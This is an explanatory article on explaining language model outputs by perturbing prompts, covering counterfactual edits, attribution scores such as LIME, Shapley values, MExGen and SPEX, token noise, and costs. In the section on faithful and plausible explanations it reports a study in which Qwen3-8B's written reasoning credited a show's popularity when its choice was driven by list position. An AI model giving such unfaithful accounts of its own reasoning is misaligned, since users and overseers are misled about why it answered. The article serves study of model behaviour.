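# Prompt perturbation as an explanation of language model outputs for end users

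## What it means to explain an answer by changing the prompt

Prompt perturbation is a way of explaining an answer from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone deliberately changes the prompt (the perturbation), runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, any pasted document, the earlier conversation, and often instructions from the company running the service, which the user may never see. The method does not require access to the model's inner workings, so people outside the company that built the model can use it.

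In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma put the range at 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers misstated the range in this way. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, one of 30 new answers contained the mistake.

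The result supports a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement that the output would have been different if a specific part of the prompt had been different. In this case, the explanation is that Gemma would almost always have given the right range if the parameters had been given neutral names.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model rarely gives the same answer twice, even to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, the model turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This picking, known as sampling, usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At a low temperature, the program picks the most likely tokens nearly every time, while a high temperature gives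 unlikely tokens a greater chance. Since each new token depends on the text before it, a single early difference can lead to two very different answers. Each pick also uses the next number from a random number generator, so repeating an answer exactly requires resetting the generator as well as reusing the prompt, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates with a few lines of code.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services return differing answers even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token and the variation should disappear. *Dating the Model* (2026) lists several causes, including the number of requests a server processes together, the calculation's numerical precision and the type of graphics chip. Customers usually control none of these.

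The comparison should therefore use a behavior rate, the share of repeated answers to one prompt that show a given feature. For the Gemma case, the researchers defined the feature with a yes-or-no question (does the answer treat `max` as roughly the top of the range?), fixed the question before running any edits, and had a second model apply it to every answer. Renaming the parameters lowered the rate from 87% to 3%. A user who tried each version only once could easily have missed even this large an effect. At those rates, in about one in six such comparisons, both answers show the feature or both lack it.

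With open-ended writing the overlap is greater. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, had GPT-2, a small early model, respond 100 times to a request for "a horrible short story about a dog", and scored each story's sentiment with a separate program. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the stories were positive on average, though many were still gloomy. The 200 runs show how removing the word changes the average, but not whether a particular gloomy story would have been cheerful without it, and users usually want that particular story explained.

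### What the user learns, and what stays unknown

In the Gemma case, the user learns that the answer depended on the names of two parameters. The mistake appeared in 57% of answers when the parameters were named `upper` and `lower`, and in 20% when they were named `range` and `offset`. Changing only `max` to `a` lowered the rate to about 17%, so most of the effect depended on the two original names appearing together. Karvonen and colleagues also tried the function without the animation script around it, and the rate was still 93%, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Even with a comment in the code explaining what each parameter does, 73% of the answers were wrong.

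When a function's names suggest limits that its arithmetic does not enforce, a programmer has good reason to check the model's summary by hand. Adding a comment is a poor substitute for changing the names.

The researchers think Gemma arrived at the wrong range because it gives too much weight to names that suggest a range, and the graded results for `upper` and `range` fit that reading well. They say explicitly that an explanation in their sense is a claim about behavior, which further edits can test. They do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation or the training data that produced the behavior. Two models with quite different internals could produce the same 60 answers.

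### Scores and edits

A perturbation-based explanation can be an edit that changes the output, as with the renamed parameters, or an attribution score, which measures how much one part of the prompt contributed to the output. Software typically computes these scores by leaving out parts of the prompt and recording how the output changes, then shows them by highlighting words in stronger or weaker colors.

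Both forms are older than chatbots. Researchers developed them for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In 2014 Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the category of a text. One web page counted as adult content until they removed six words. One of these was "welcome", which seemed odd until they recalled that adult sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. Scores for single words became popular with LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. LIME repeatedly deletes words at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Applied to a program that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, it showed that the program relied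 on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the counterfactual form to automated decisions about people. Their standard example is a loan applicant who learns that they would have received the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

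The two forms give different information and are easy to confuse. Suppose a credit system turns an applicant down, and annual income and loan amount get the highest scores. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that the applicant can do little with these scores. A higher income might be enough, both figures might need to change, or changing both might still fail. A factor with a large score may not even have affected the decision, because it can raise the estimated risk of default by several points without moving the estimate across the bank's cut-off.

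An edit can also leave something out, because several different edits may each change the answer. In another of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, a system flags a card payment made abroad at a casino, and removing either the location or the type of purchase would lift the flag. A customer who hears only about the location has a true but incomplete explanation. A working edit still seems more useful than scores to someone deciding what to do next. Scores are better suited to a long prompt when the user doesn't know where to start looking.

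What an edit reveals also depends on what it changes. The simplest kind changes the wording and tries to keep the request the same. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, one story turned from light comedy into psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted"; with "I love being accepted" it remained a comedy. A second kind changes a fact about a person, such as the loan applicant's income, sex or nationality. A third changes the framing but keeps the facts. Karvonen and colleagues used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and compared a neutral question about the post with a version in which the user first states a firm opinion on who was at fault.

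How a user should respond to a changed answer depends on what changed in the prompt. If a harmless rewording flips the answer, the answer was fragile and the user has reason to distrust it. If a higher income turns a refused loan into an approved one, the system may be working correctly, but the same flip after a change of nationality would be grounds for a complaint. If the answer changes to match the user's stated opinion, it mostly repeats that opinion. These kinds of change can overlap. For example, swapping the first name on a job application alters only one word, but it also changes whatever the name suggests about the applicant's sex and origin.

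### Faithful, plausible and predictive explanations

People can be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong about the model. In the standard terms, which come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausible as convincing regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct.

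In a case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model's stated reason for its answer differed from what changing the prompt revealed. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about any two. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 answers, and its written reasoning gave a plausible explanation, the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, its popularity was unchanged, but the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. That is about as often as it would appear if two shows were picked at random.

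Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. In their view, asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't guard against this, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation always simplifies, so it will fail on some input, and they recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for the use at hand.

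One way to test an explanation without opening the model is to check how well it helps people predict the model's answers to changed prompts. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The paper measures the property in two ways. Precision is the share of such predictions that match the model's answers, counting only the changed prompts for which the explanation allows a prediction. Generality is the variety of those prompts, computed as one minus their average similarity to each other.

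An explanation can score low on precision without containing a false statement. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone reading this would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and plausibility across their tests, so asking users which explanations they approve of is a poor way to find the predictive ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has since given human users a version of the test before and after they see the explanation.

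The explanation of Gemma's mistake does fairly well by this standard. A reader who knows only that `max` and `min` cause trouble because they suggest a range would expect `upper` and `lower` to cause trouble too, and they did in more than half of the answers.

An explanation that helps people do their work is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model relied on.

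### How an end user differs from a developer

Most of the studies above come from researchers who ran the models themselves or had programs query them thousands of times. Chat users have much less control. Some services do not offer a temperature setting; *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 did not, so its researchers ran the same task three times to gauge the variation. Users also cannot control every part of the prompt. In the experiments behind *Dating the Model*, the model returned identical outputs across runs once the researchers held the current date in the hidden instructions constant. A user who tries one version of a question on Monday and the other on Tuesday may therefore have changed both the question and the date. Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of the prompt, so a fair comparison needs a new conversation for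 each attempt.

Testing an answer this way also takes a lot of work. The automated investigator that Karvonen and colleagues built ran 10 to 15 edits for each behavior in its thorough mode, with 30 answers per edit, for a total of 300 to 450 answers on top of the original 30. Each investigation cost one or two dollars, not counting the cost of running the model under study, and cheaper investigating models cost less than a tenth of that. Those fees are trivial for a company, but doing the same work by hand would take hours of copying and pasting, and few people will do that over one doubtful answer. Tools can do some of the work. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a program for close reading that sends a prompt 3 to 20 times, measures how much the answers overlap, and tries small, automatically generated rewordings.

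Whatever tool people use, they still need judgment to decide what to change. An edit should alter only one thing, which is hard to achieve. Karvonen and colleagues had a leading AI model write their edits and still discarded about a tenth of the resulting test items because more than one thing had changed. Reading the results also takes some skill. Ribeiro and colleagues noted early on that what counts as understandable depends on the audience, and that laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted words than with the diagrams a specialist can follow.

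The largest difference is probably purpose. Developers look at single answers to repair the system, so they care about patterns that recur across many prompts. Martens and Provost distinguished developers' needs from those of managers, who decide whether to deploy a system, and customers, who want a specific decision justified. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what would bring a better result next time. They argue that none of these requires an account of the system's internal logic. Each aim still requires someone who can run the system again with a changed input. A chatbot user can do that, but a loan applicant assessed by a bank's model never saw the prompt and cannot edit it. This is why Wachter and colleagues want the organizations behind automated decisions to supply the counterfactuals themselves,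 for approvals as well as refusals.

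## Scoring the parts of a prompt by leaving them out

Attribution scores are most useful for a pasted contract or a long conversation, which can contain hundreds of sentences. But different ways of leaving parts out can give very different scores for the same answer.

### Three ways to compute a score

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks when it ends. Two phrases give the date, one on the first page and one in a schedule at the back. The model gives the right date with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains at least one of them, and 0.1 if it contains neither.

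The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and scores it by subtracting the new result from the original. Without the first-page phrase, the model still has the schedule, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the phrase scores 0. The phrase in the schedule scores 0 for the same reason. The answer depends almost entirely on these two phrases, but a user who sees the scores would conclude that the model used neither, and perhaps that it guessed the date. If the user then cut both phrases as irrelevant, the model would no longer give that answer.

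LIME, the method that exposed the classifier relying on "Posting" and "Host", removes random groups of parts instead. It records each version of the prompt as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each part kept, and finds the weighted sum *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ that best matches the outputs. Each *z* is a part's one or zero, and the *w* multiplying it is that part's score. The contract has only four versions, and weighting them equally gives each phrase a score of 0.4, with the constant *w*₀ at 0.3. The fit is poor because a simple sum cannot represent that either phrase is enough. It predicts 0.3 with neither phrase, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. LIME normally gives more weight to versions close to the original prompt. In this example, giving less weight to the version with neither phrase moves both scores closer to zero.

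The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the people who produced it. The calculation starts with every part removed and puts the parts back one by one, noting how much the output changes as each arrives. A part's score is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\omega}\Big[v\big(S_i(\omega)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

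Here *n* is the number of parts, *ω* is one of the *n*! orders in which they can be added, *Sᵢ(ω)* is the set of parts added before part *i*, and *v* is the output for a given set. In the contract, whichever phrase is added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each phrase comes first in half the orders, so each scores 0.4.

The two scores add up to 0.8, the full difference the phrases make. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has this property and these three: parts that always contribute equally get equal scores, a part that never changes the output gets zero, and a part's score for the sum of two results is the sum of its scores for each. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the proof assumes a system that always returns the same output for the same input, so sampled answers can break these guarantees. Reading a probability directly from the model avoids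 the problem, and measuring how often a behavior occurs across many answers reduces it.

Even an exact Shapley value leaves out something the user needs. Two phrases can score 0.4 each in three quite different situations:

| How the phrases work | Probability with neither, one, both | Effect of leaving one out | Effect of adding one alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
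| Each adds the same amount | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both are necessary | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, reports each part's Shapley value along with the effect of leaving that part out and the effect of adding it alone. The two extra numbers come from prompts that the software runs anyway. Theorists have proved general limits on what can be learned from such scores.

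Some programs remove a part by deleting it, and others mask it, which means replacing it with a placeholder such as an underscore. Either way, the model receives unnatural text, and its response may not show how it behaves on ordinary prompts. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes replacing a place name with another place name instead. This keeps the sentence natural, but the score then measures the difference between two places instead of the effect of mentioning a place.

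### Turning free text into a number

All three methods subtract one output from another, so the outputs must be numbers. A model's probability for a single token works well, but users mostly want whole answers explained. Scoring every output token separately quickly produces too many scores to read. A question of eight tokens and an answer of six produce 48, according to Mindful Modeler. Many users also cannot get the probabilities, because GPT-5 and Claude do not return them and some other services return them only for the most likely tokens.

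Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, address both problems with MExGen, a system that explains summaries and answers based on a document. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen keeps the original answer fixed and calculates how likely the model would be to write it from the shortened document. It averages the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers do not automatically score lower.

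If only text is available, the model writes a new answer from the shortened document, and a second program measures how similar it is to the original answer. The researchers tried five measures. Two convert the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists. One of these compares the texts as wholes, and the other, BERTScore, compares them token by token. Another two measure how likely a small language model would be to produce the original answer from the new one. The last uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

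These measures respond to changes in wording that a user may not care about. In the paper's example, a model reads a short biography, is asked where Beyoncé was born, and answers "She was born and raised in Houston". When "and raised" is removed from the prompt, it answers "She was born in Houston", and the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.4 even though the city is the same. Someone who only wants to know why the model named Houston would do better to check whether each new answer names it, much as Karvonen and colleagues reduced the Gemma case to a yes-or-no question.

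The choice of measure also affects which parts rank highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. For news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the rankings from BERTScore and the whole-text comparison agreed closely, at 0.91. The ranking based on the model's own probabilities agreed much less with the five text-only rankings, at 0.43 to 0.58. Two people using the same method on the same summary could therefore highlight different passages if only one of them had access to the probabilities. The researchers recommend using the probabilities where a service provides them, because those scores did best when judged by the other measures, and BERTScore as the nearest substitute.

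### From sentences to words

MExGen limits the number of queries by scoring whole sentences first, then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scoring those. It split at most three sentences for DistilBART's summaries, the top quarter for larger models, and only the top sentence for questions about a single paragraph. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) later used the same method, going from sentences to words, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

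At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out or a version of LIME or Shapley values that takes less computation. C-LIME, its variant of LIME, tries only five to ten versions of the prompt per part, where standard LIME uses thousands, and removes no more than two or three parts at once. L-SHAP, the Shapley variant, removes a part only in combination with its close neighbors, so it would miss the link between the two dates in the contract, which are many pages apart.

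To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts first, until a fifth of the text was gone, and measured how far the output had moved from the original. If the ranking is good, the output changes a lot after only a few deletions. They summarized each test as an area under a curve, where higher is better, and compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a Shapley method from a widely used software library. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many queries as MExGen. The best MExGen variant scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was 57.0 to 38.5, for the model Llama-3-8B answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In the remaining combination, PartitionSHAP scored higher, by 33.2 to 32.1.

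Leave-one-out came within 2.5 points of the best variant every time. This is partly because all the variants used leave-one-out to choose the sentences with the larger models. But it also did nearly as well on DistilBART, where the methods differed throughout (13.1 against 13.8 on one set of news articles), so the failure in the contract example seems to have been uncommon in these documents. This is somewhat reassuring for users who can run only the simplest method, though contracts and medical files may repeat their key facts more often than news stories do. The test also checks deletion-based scores by deleting more text, so good results show that the scores are faithful to the effects of deletion, but not how the model would react to rewording.

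The researchers also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary they had just written. For Granite-3.3-8B, a small IBM model, MExGen with probabilities scored 19.0 and 17.4 on the two news datasets, while the model's own rankings scored 9.5 and 7.1. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. MExGen with a text-only measure scored 12.7 and 14.1, while DeepSeek's own rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5. On the second dataset, DeepSeek's own ranking scored the same as leave-one-out.

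Eighty-eight machine learning practitioners at a large technology company compared pairs of highlighted articles and chose the one that better explained how DistilBART had produced its summary. They preferred highlights based on BERTScore to those based on the model's probabilities by 57% to 35%. They also rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.011) but had no clear preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57).

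The practitioners' ratings seem to disagree with the automated tests, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues think the two broadly agree. On the same kind of summary, the automated test scored C-LIME and L-SHAP almost equally, at 13.6 and 13.8, and PartitionSHAP much worse, at 9.4. The practitioners noticed a difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP but missed PartitionSHAP's larger gap. They saw the article, the summary and the colors, but never what the model wrote when a highlighted passage was missing, so their ratings measure only how plausible the explanations looked. The researchers acknowledge that the study captures perception. If experienced practitioners cannot pick out the more faithful highlights by eye, ordinary users probably cannot either.

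### Parts that work together

Separate scores can't express a fact such as "either phrase is enough". One way to express it is with an interaction, which is the effect two parts have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For two phrases, it equals the result with both, minus the result with each one alone, plus the result with neither. In the contract example, this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the negative sign means the phrases are substitutes. If both phrases were necessary, the interaction would be +0.8.

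*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from their combination. Masking "never" alone turns the review negative.

Finding interactions in a long prompt is difficult because there are so many candidates. A prompt with 100 parts has about 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups usually matter and that these are small. It writes the output as a sum over groups of parts,

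$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|T\cap S|}F(T)$$

where *S* is the set of parts still visible, *T* runs through the possible groups, and *F(T)* is the strength of a group. A group's contribution changes sign depending on whether an even or odd number of its parts are visible. SPEX chooses its maskings so that each query carries information about many groups at once, then recovers the few strong ones with the mathematics that corrects errors in digital transmissions.

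To check the result, Kang and colleagues used the recovered groups to predict the output for thousands of new random maskings. On long inputs, these predictions were up to about 20% better than predictions from single-part scores. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

The most useful case for an end user is an error by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and nobody had any reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92% of the time. Shapley scores attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing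 them with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. SPEX had found an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate almost to zero. The model had apparently recognized the trolley problem and answered the original version. A user with only the single-word scores would have replaced just "trolley", seen little improvement and probably stopped trying synonyms.

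SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of parts matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Their method masks random sets of parts, trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. It works less well when a group matters but its subgroups do not. They also report that Shapley scores, although they add up to the right total, can predict the output for new maskings less accurately than guessing the average every time.

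Both papers acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than single scores. Highlighting can show that a word matters, but there is no obvious way to use it to show that four words matter only together.

### Token noise

Attribution methods often give high scores to words that seem irrelevant. Mohammadi called this problem "token noise" in a March 2024 paper. According to a survey, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the paper showed that models often gave too much weight to uninformative parts of the prompt, and that this correlated strongly with wrong answers. Later in 2024, *TokenSHAP* also applied Shapley values to prompt tokens, estimating them from random samples. Mohammadi has since rewritten the paper with new results from 2026 models, which show how easily a user could misread such scores.

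In the main example, a model chooses between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi divided the question into 49 pieces and estimated each piece's Shapley value for Muse Glimmer, a Meta model. The two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the total credit, counting positive and negative scores alike. The letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B received the highest score. Across four models and questions about flights, hotels and phones, the typical share for product facts never exceeded about 40%.

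The prices affected Muse Glimmer's answer considerably. Removing any one price or travel time from the complete question moved the answer by at least 1.5 log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into one of about 82% to 18%. This was true even of the $350 price, whose Shapley value was close to zero. Shapley values average over many prompts in which most words are underscores, and a single price means little in those prompts, so they hid the importance of the prices here, as leave-one-out did with the dates in the contract. The models' choices also suggest that they used the prices and travel times. In ten of the flight questions, one flight was better in some respect and worse in none, and every model chose it with a probability above 0.9.

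The percentages also depend on how the software divides the prompt. For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the typical share of the prices and times was 19% when every word counted separately, 41% when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases, and 65% when all the other words formed a single part. A colored display is therefore hard to interpret unless the user knows how the software divided the text.

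These scores can be most misleading for hidden instructions. Mohammadi put the sentence "You are a consumer" before the question, where companies put their own instructions. The probability of Gemma 4 12B choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.92 to 0.56, but the sentence received about 1% of the credit. An instruction can change how a model treats the rest of the prompt while its score stays near zero.

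Token noise is easiest to see in complete prompts, which have no underscores to complicate the results. Five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.92 to 0.59. Four invisible characters reversed Muse Glimmer's preference. Mohammadi picked these cases to show that such shifts can happen, but a broader test also found strong effects from harmless changes. It combined ten harmless changes of wording and layout with a $150 change in price and divided the credit among them. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the harmless changes together outweighed the price in half of the 16 flight questions. The two Gemma models did better, with the price outweighing the harmless changes in three quarters of the questions.

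The surrounding wording can reverse the effect of an edit. In the original question, adding "only" before the $200 price made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Mohammadi then tried the same edit in 1,024 equivalent wordings, including the original. It raised the probability of that choice in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A single test would have shown a user the word's effect in that prompt, but would not have reliably predicted its effect in another wording.

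### What the scores cost

A contract of about 2,000 words might contain 100 sentences. The number of model calls needed to score every sentence once varies enormously with the method:

| Method | Approximate model calls for 100 sentences |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| L-SHAP, one neighbor on each side | 400 |
| C-LIME, 5 to 10 versions per sentence | 500 to 1,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |
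| Shapley values, 1,000 random orders | 100,000 |
| Shapley values, exact | 10³⁰ |

Scoring the contract word by word with leave-one-out would take about 2,000 calls. Assuming 20 words to a sentence, a coarse-to-fine search that scores the sentences first and then the words of the three highest-scoring sentences would take about 160. Using larger parts reduces the number further. Mohammadi's flight question took 50,000 prompts when divided into 49 pieces and 32 when divided into five, but the shift in the percentages shows that the coarser division measures something different.

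These figures assume one call per version, which is enough when the service returns probabilities or the model always gives the same answer. On an ordinary chat service, each version has to be run several times. At 30 runs each, as in the Gemma case, even leave-one-out on the 100 sentences takes about 3,000 calls.

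## Finding an edit that changes the output

Attribution scores point to parts of a prompt that may matter, but they don't identify an edit that changes the output. For the contract that states its end date twice, leave-one-out scored both phrases at zero. A search that also removed pairs of parts would find that the model stops giving the date only when both phrases are missing. Goethals and colleagues, who ran the two versions of the dog story, designed this kind of search for generated text and call its results prompt-counterfactual explanations.

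### From categories to free text

Goethals and colleagues see four obstacles to extending counterfactual explanations from classifiers to language models. The most obvious is telling whether the output has meaningfully changed. A classifier returns a category, so a change is easy to see, whereas almost any edit to a prompt changes some of the words in a generated text. The researchers therefore add a second program that checks each text for one feature, such as negative sentiment, and treat the model and the checker as a single system. Any mistakes the checker makes carry over into the explanation.

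Older methods are also hard to apply to prompts because they treat a document as an unordered collection of words, while the meaning of a prompt depends on order and grammar. The framework lets the user decide whether the parts are words, sentences, whole documents, or only those words that reveal someone's gender. The user must also decide what replaces a removed part. Goethals and colleagues mostly use underscores, which mark where text was removed.

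The last obstacle is that the same prompt can produce different outputs each time it is run. Goethals and colleagues therefore run each version several times and combine the results into one score, such as the average sentiment or how often a behavior occurs. The user sets a threshold for that score. If the threshold is an average sentiment of zero, removing "horrible" from the dog prompt is enough. Someone who wanted almost no gloomy stories would need a different edit and might not find one, since the shorter prompt still produces many. For toxic output, which is rare, the researchers set a much lower threshold.

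An explanation is then a set of parts *E* that meets three conditions:

$$f(S)>t,\qquad f(S\setminus E)\le t,\qquad f(S\setminus E')>t\ \text{ for every smaller } E'\subset E$$

Here *S* is the prompt, *f* is the score over repeated answers and *t* is the threshold. The original prompt scores above *t*, removing *E* brings the score to *t* or below, and removing only part of *E* does not. "Smallest" means that nothing in *E* is superfluous, so one prompt can have both a one-word explanation and an unrelated three-word explanation.

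### How the search works

The algorithm, PCE-1, works through the prompt as follows:

1. It runs the original prompt several times and computes the score. If the score is not above the threshold, it stops, because there is nothing to explain.
2. It masks each part in turn, runs each masked prompt the same number of times and records the scores.
3. It returns the parts that are enough on their own, beginning with the most effective.
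4. It combines the remaining parts into pairs and then larger groups. Among groups of the same size, it first tries those whose members lowered the score most when masked alone.
5. Whenever a group works, it returns that group and skips every larger group that contains it.

The search ends when it has found enough explanations or run out of time. In most of their experiments, Goethals and colleagues ran each version of the prompt ten times and stopped the search at five explanations or 60 seconds. For a ten-word prompt, testing the original and the ten versions with one word masked takes 110 runs, and testing all 45 versions with two words masked would take another 450. Asking the model which edit would change its answer takes much less computation, but the reply is only a prediction until someone runs the edited prompt.

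Sometimes the search finds no edit that changes the output. This can be informative, because it may mean that the model favors the same output whatever the prompt contains, in which case no explanation of this kind exists. It can also mean that the search ran out of time before reaching a group that would change the output.

### Headlines and stories

Goethals and colleagues had two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, write articles from news headlines. A classifier labeled each article as left, center or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly produced right-leaning articles, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and searched for words that, when masked, reduced the number of right-leaning articles to five or fewer out of ten.

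One headline was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". With both models, eight of ten articles leaned right. For LLaMA, masking "RFK" lowered the number to three, as did masking "after" and "accusation" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" lowered it to zero, and masking "challenges" or even "to" lowered it to one.

Few readers would have suspected "to", and Goethals and colleagues argue that explanations like this may be the most important because nothing in the prompt suggests them. But the underscore that replaces the word may itself have caused the change. With "Tesla to lay off more than 10% of workforce, report says", OLMo's count fell from eight to zero when the mask covered "to", "off", "more" or "workforce". Since masking any of these ordinary words had the same effect, which word is masked probably matters less than the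 damage to the headline. Adding an underscore without hiding any word would be a simple way to test this. The search found an average of 4.8 explanations per headline for OLMo, close to the maximum of five, and 3.1 for LLaMA.

A further test gives better evidence that some of the words matter. The researchers listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. They then chose the 100 headlines in which these words were most common, from more than 21,000 they had not yet used. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for 100 random ones (p = 0.008). The subject of the headlines could still explain the difference, because headlines that mention Netanyahu or Trump differ from random ones in more than one word.

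They then replaced the listed words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share fell to 31.4%, below even the share for the random headlines. This comparison is better evidence that wording matters because it keeps the events the same. However, the researchers did not replace an equal number of other words, so some of the drop may come from rewording in general.

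Their study of stories shows why that control matters. They masked sentences instead of words in long prompts that led to negative stories. One prompt mocked an argument about natural rights by applying it to dog ownership. LLaMA's stories scored 0.96 out of 1 for negative sentiment. Masking two sentences, including "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral", brought the score to zero. Masking the same two sentences also worked for OLMo.

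A prompt with masked sentences isn't usable, so Goethals and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the sentences that the search had identified. OLMo's average negative sentiment fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, nearly three quarters of the same improvement. They suggest that random paraphrasing did so well because the random choice included a sentence from the explanation in 31.6% of cases, and because chatbots tend to make text more positive when they paraphrase it. The search therefore added little, at least when the goal was to repair the prompt. The standard deviations, between 0.26 and 0.37, are also large compared with the 0.03 difference between the two methods.

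### Deleting, masking and rewording

An edit that reveals a cause may differ from the edit a user would want to keep. Different edits also test different things, as one of the headlines shows:

| Edit | Headline after the edit | What a changed output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel | Mentioning Netanyahu matters |
| Masking | _ government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel | Mentioning Netanyahu matters, or the underscore does |
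| Synonym | Israeli prime minister's government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel | The name matters, even though the person is the same |
| Rewriting | Netanyahu's cabinet has voted to shut down Al Jazeera in Israel | Something in the phrasing matters |

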